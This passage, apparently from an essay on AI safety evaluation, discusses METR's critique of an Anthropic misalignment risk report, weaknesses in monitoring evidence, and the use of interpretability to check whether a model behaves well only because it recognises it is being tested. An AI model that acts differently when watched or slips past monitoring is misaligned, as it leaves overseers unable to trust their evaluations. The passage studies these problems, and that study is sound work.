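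The reason for the conclusion determines how long it will hold. Effective safeguards might also work on the next model, but a model's limited ability is no protection once a more capable one arrives. Someone who knew only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could easily apply the conclusion to later models without new evidence.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the methods would have produced it whether the risk was high or low. The same is true of a heat map if an analyst could have found a helpful one either way.

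After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, such as security, but an adjudicator who saw only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

### Could mechanistic evidence fill the gap?

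Researchers could try to find the internal activity that occurs when a model suspects it is being tested, suppress that activity, and run the test again. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good results would deserve much less weight.

If the model behaved equally well with its recognition of the test suppressed, the results would deserve somewhat more weight. But the researchers might have missed some of the relevant activity, or the model might have recognised the test in another way. Suppressing the activity could also have disrupted something else, including whatever would have led the model to misbehave. In 2025, tracing a model's computation gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions researchers tried. Methods may have improved since then, but a partial account does not rule out any of these possibilities.

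Evidence about a model's inner workings is better at revealing a reason for doubt than at ruling one out, and it can't yet replace tests in realistic conditions.
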